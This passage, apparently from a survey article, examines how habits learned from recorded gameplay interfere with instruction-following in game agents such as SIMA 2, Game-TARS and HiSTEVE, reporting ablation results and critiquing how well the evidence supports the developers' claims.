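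The SIMA 2 tests that come closest to removing the goal limit how many actions the agent can take after completing an instruction. An agent that went straight back to ordinary play would exceed the limit and fail. The developers had included training examples in which nothing happens after the task is complete. OpenAI did the reverse with VPT, removing idle frames. Passing these tests would show that SIMA 2 had learned to stop, but its tendency to keep playing might still return in a game or situation where the examples of stopping had less influence.

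In a later experiment, SIMA 2 practised in *ASKA* without human demonstrations. Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, deducting points for unnecessary actions. Over several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, the agent's scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed set of tasks. Because the score also depends on avoiding unnecessary actions, it can't separate improved skill from reduced wandering.

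### Pressing the familiar key

Wang and colleagues describe most directly how habit influences an agent's behavior. Their agent, Game-TARS, also builds on models that accept text and images. They trained it on more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. Including text, pictures and recordings of other computer tasks, the pretraining data came to about 500 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data. Game-TARS acts by moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, so it can use the same set of actions in any game.

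After this pretraining, the model had two bad habits:

- It tended to use controls from its training even when they were wrong for the current game. If the prompt said that the up arrow made the character jump, it might still press Space.
- It tended to press common keys whatever was happening. The main example is W, which moves the character forward in many games.

The first is a conflict between an instruction and a habit, like the test in which VPT made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one, and it probably has the same cause. If Space means jump in nearly all the recordings, a model can predict the keypress from the picture alone, and using the prompt doesn't improve its predictions.

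To correct this, the team randomly changed the keys in the recordings during post-training, the shorter training stage that follows pretraining. In one clip, they might change every W to an X and state in the prompt that X moves the character forward. The player's behaviour stays the same, but the model can no longer predict the key without learning what it means in that clip.

The effect is easier to see with the action and its key written separately. Let m be what the player does, such as moving forward, and let b(m) be the key that the prompt assigns to it. The probability of key k is then

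π(k | h, b) = Σ π(m | h), summed over every m for which b(m) = k

where h is the history so far. When b is the same in every recording, the model can learn which key to press without ever reading b. Now suppose that the key for moving forward could be any of 26 letters with equal probability. A model that knows the player is about to move forward but ignores the prompt can give the right key a probability of only 1 in 26. This adds log 26, or about 3.3 nats, to its loss for that keypress. Reading the prompt removes the whole of this extra loss.

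Unlike VPT's captions, the prompts are therefore informative even though players never do anything unusual.

The remedy has two weaknesses. The model also sees its earlier actions, so once X has appeared in a clip, the model can copy it without using the prompt. The prompt is therefore essential mainly when a control first appears. The developers also want the model to learn from earlier actions, and they hide the description of the controls in some training examples to force it to do so.

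Changing the keys also leaves π(m | h) as it was. If players run forward most of the time, the model still learns to run forward most of the time, only with a different key. Wang and colleagues say that the method reduces the imbalance between common and rare actions, but it does so only for individual keys, not for the behaviour they produce. At best, this training overrides a habit about controls and leaves habits about how to play the game unchanged.

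Post-training used about 2,000 hours of play from about 500 games, with an explicit instruction for each recording. It also trained the model to infer actions from the frames before and after them, as VPT's inverse dynamics model does. Wang and colleagues explain convincingly why the method should work, but they give no evidence of how well it does. They don't report how often the model pressed the wrong key before or after this training, and they never test the model without the key changes.

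### Repeating the last action

The ablations in *Game-TARS*, experiments that change or remove one part of a system, concern two other features. The first is the pretraining loss. Players hold keys down for long stretches, so in over 90% of frames the action is the same as in the frame before. A model can therefore do well on most frames by repeating itself. To discourage this, the team halved the weight of an action each time it recurred:

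wₜ = (1/2)^(kₜ − 1)

where kₜ counts how many frames in a row the action has lasted, including the current one. A key held for 60 frames then has a total weight of about 2 instead of 60.

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Decaying loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on recorded play | 59% | 47% |
| Correct predictions when the model predicted a change of action | 12% | 39% |
| Success at exploring and handling objects in Minecraft | 44.9% | 46.2% |
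| Success in combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success with crafting and other menus | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The model with the ordinary loss predicted players' actions better overall but played worse. It had learned that players usually continue what they are doing, but not when they stop. The new loss improved combat a lot, but the improvement in exploring and handling objects is small enough to be due to chance. The finished model can still hold a button for the ten seconds needed to break obsidian, so the new loss evidently didn't remove useful repetition.

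This experiment changes the gameplay prior before any steering. It shows that some of an agent's apparent resistance to steering can come from how its developers weighted the recordings. *CrafterDojo* gives more weight to surprising actions for a similar reason, but does so when teaching the policy to follow goals.

The second set of ablations varied how often the model reasons in words before acting.

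| Test | Never | At every step | At selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, success rate | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| *Doom*, a shooting game, reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Racing game, time to first checkpoint | 12.4 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| *2048*, a number puzzle, score | 445 | 986 | 924 |

Without reasoning, the model did best in *Doom*, which rewards quick reactions, and scored less than half as much in *2048*, where planning matters more. Reasoning at every step also caused mistakes, since the model sometimes decided that it had already reached its goal and stopped. Even without reasoning, it succeeded at 55% of the Minecraft tasks. Much of its ability therefore doesn't depend on reasoning, but some of what it does without reasoning may be a response to the instruction rather than habit, because it still reads the prompt.

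Game-TARS also played games that were not in its training. It beat people new to the games in two of four browser games. The team reported the model's best score from at least five attempts and the best score from at least four people. Best scores are a reasonable estimate of what a model can do, but they can hide unwanted habits, because a model that falls back on familiar keys in four out of five attempts can still get a good best score. The team didn't test the model on these games before post-training, so the results don't show how much that stage helped.

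### One mouse movement with two meanings

A familiar control can also cause problems within a single game when its effect changes. In Minecraft, moving the mouse normally turns the player's view, but it moves the cursor when a menu is open. Tang and colleagues found that training on both kinds of play pulled parts of HiSTEVE's network in different directions.

HiSTEVE's remedy is almost the opposite of the one in *Game-TARS*, which changes the controls at random so that the model has to read what they mean. HiSTEVE uses separate symbols for mouse movements in the world and in menus, and separate scaling factors in the network for the two. With neither change, it succeeded at 41.1% of a set of short Minecraft tasks. Separate symbols alone raised this to 61.9%, separate scaling alone to 57.3%, and both together to 80.7%. Some failures that look like a habit overriding an instruction may therefore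 come from one skill interfering with another.

HiSTEVE's training had three stages. The first taught a general vision-language model about Minecraft with questions and captioned pictures. The second was imitation learning on recordings that included VPT's gameplay data and scripted examples of crafting. In the third, reinforcement learning, the team compared several attempts from the same starting point and rewarded changes in the game, such as a new item in the inventory. A KL penalty, KL(trained ‖ reference), kept the agent near a fixed reference policy. The team also replayed examples of play outside menus to keep the agent from losing those skills.

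| Training | World tasks | Menu tasks | All short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.7% | 46.2% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| With Minecraft knowledge first | 71.4% | 58.9% | 65.1% | 14.3% |
| With knowledge and reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 71.6% | 80.7% | 14.3% |

The team introduced reinforcement learning mainly to make the agent more reliable in menus, but the agent's success at mining and fighting rose even more. There is no sign here of the forgetting that plain fine-tuning caused in NetHack. However, the team didn't report a run without the penalty or the replay, so it is unclear whether the agent needed either. The first stage, which taught the agent knowledge without any play, helped about as much as the rewards did.

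Most of the agent's mistakes that Tang and colleagues describe don't look like a return to default play. When the agent failed at menu tasks, it often opened the correct menu but then put an item in the wrong place or didn't collect the result. An agent that had ignored its instruction would more likely have done something else entirely. The system ends each short task once it seems complete, partly because an agent that continues too long may undo its own work.

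All these tests took place in Minecraft, so they don't show how the training would affect HiSTEVE in an unfamiliar game. Tang and colleagues suggest that policies trained on many games, including SIMA and NitroGen, often have less precise control and are less reliable on long tasks.

### Tasks that players would do anyway

Two of these reports include results for VPT, which takes no instructions, and so give a rough idea of how often habit alone completes a Minecraft task. In the tests of Game-TARS, Wang and colleagues found these success rates:

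| Tasks | VPT | STEVE-1 | Game-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 6.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Menus | 0.8% | 3.2% | 55.4% |
| Combat | 3.6% | 3.9% | 66.1% |

VPT and Game-TARS have different habits, so subtracting VPT's scores from Game-TARS's doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if Game-TARS were merely doing what players usually do. STEVE-1 compares much less favourably. It follows instructions well enough to collect far more dirt than VPT, yet on these tasks it succeeds hardly more often than a policy that receives no instructions. Tang and colleagues report identical scores for STEVE-1 and VPT on HiSTEVE's short tasks, including 20% for mining, though with only 15 attempts at each kind of task, the match could easily be a coincidence.

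Most of the tasks are things players do anyway, so high success rates are little evidence that an agent can follow instructions that conflict with its habits. SIMA's tests include collecting carbon, picking raspberries and using a workbench. An instruction to walk past the raspberries, or to leave a tree standing and fetch wood from a chest, would require the agent to act against what it had seen players do. SIMA's change-of-instruction tests come closer to testing such conflicts, since the agent has to abandon a task it has already begun, but the published averages combine their results with those of the other tests.

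Even a clear return to default play would be harder to interpret in agents built on language models than in VPT, because what they learn outside a game can also affect how they play it. Adding some 200 billion tokens from other games to Game-TARS's training raised its success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding pictures, text and recordings of other computer tasks raised it to 72%. If such an agent chops a tree before doing what it was told, it may be copying players, or it may have learned from text that Minecraft players start by gathering wood. Telling these explanations apart would require access to the model at each stage of training. OpenAI released VPT's checkpoints, but DeepMind said when it described SIMA that it would keep the agent in a closed environment for the time being.
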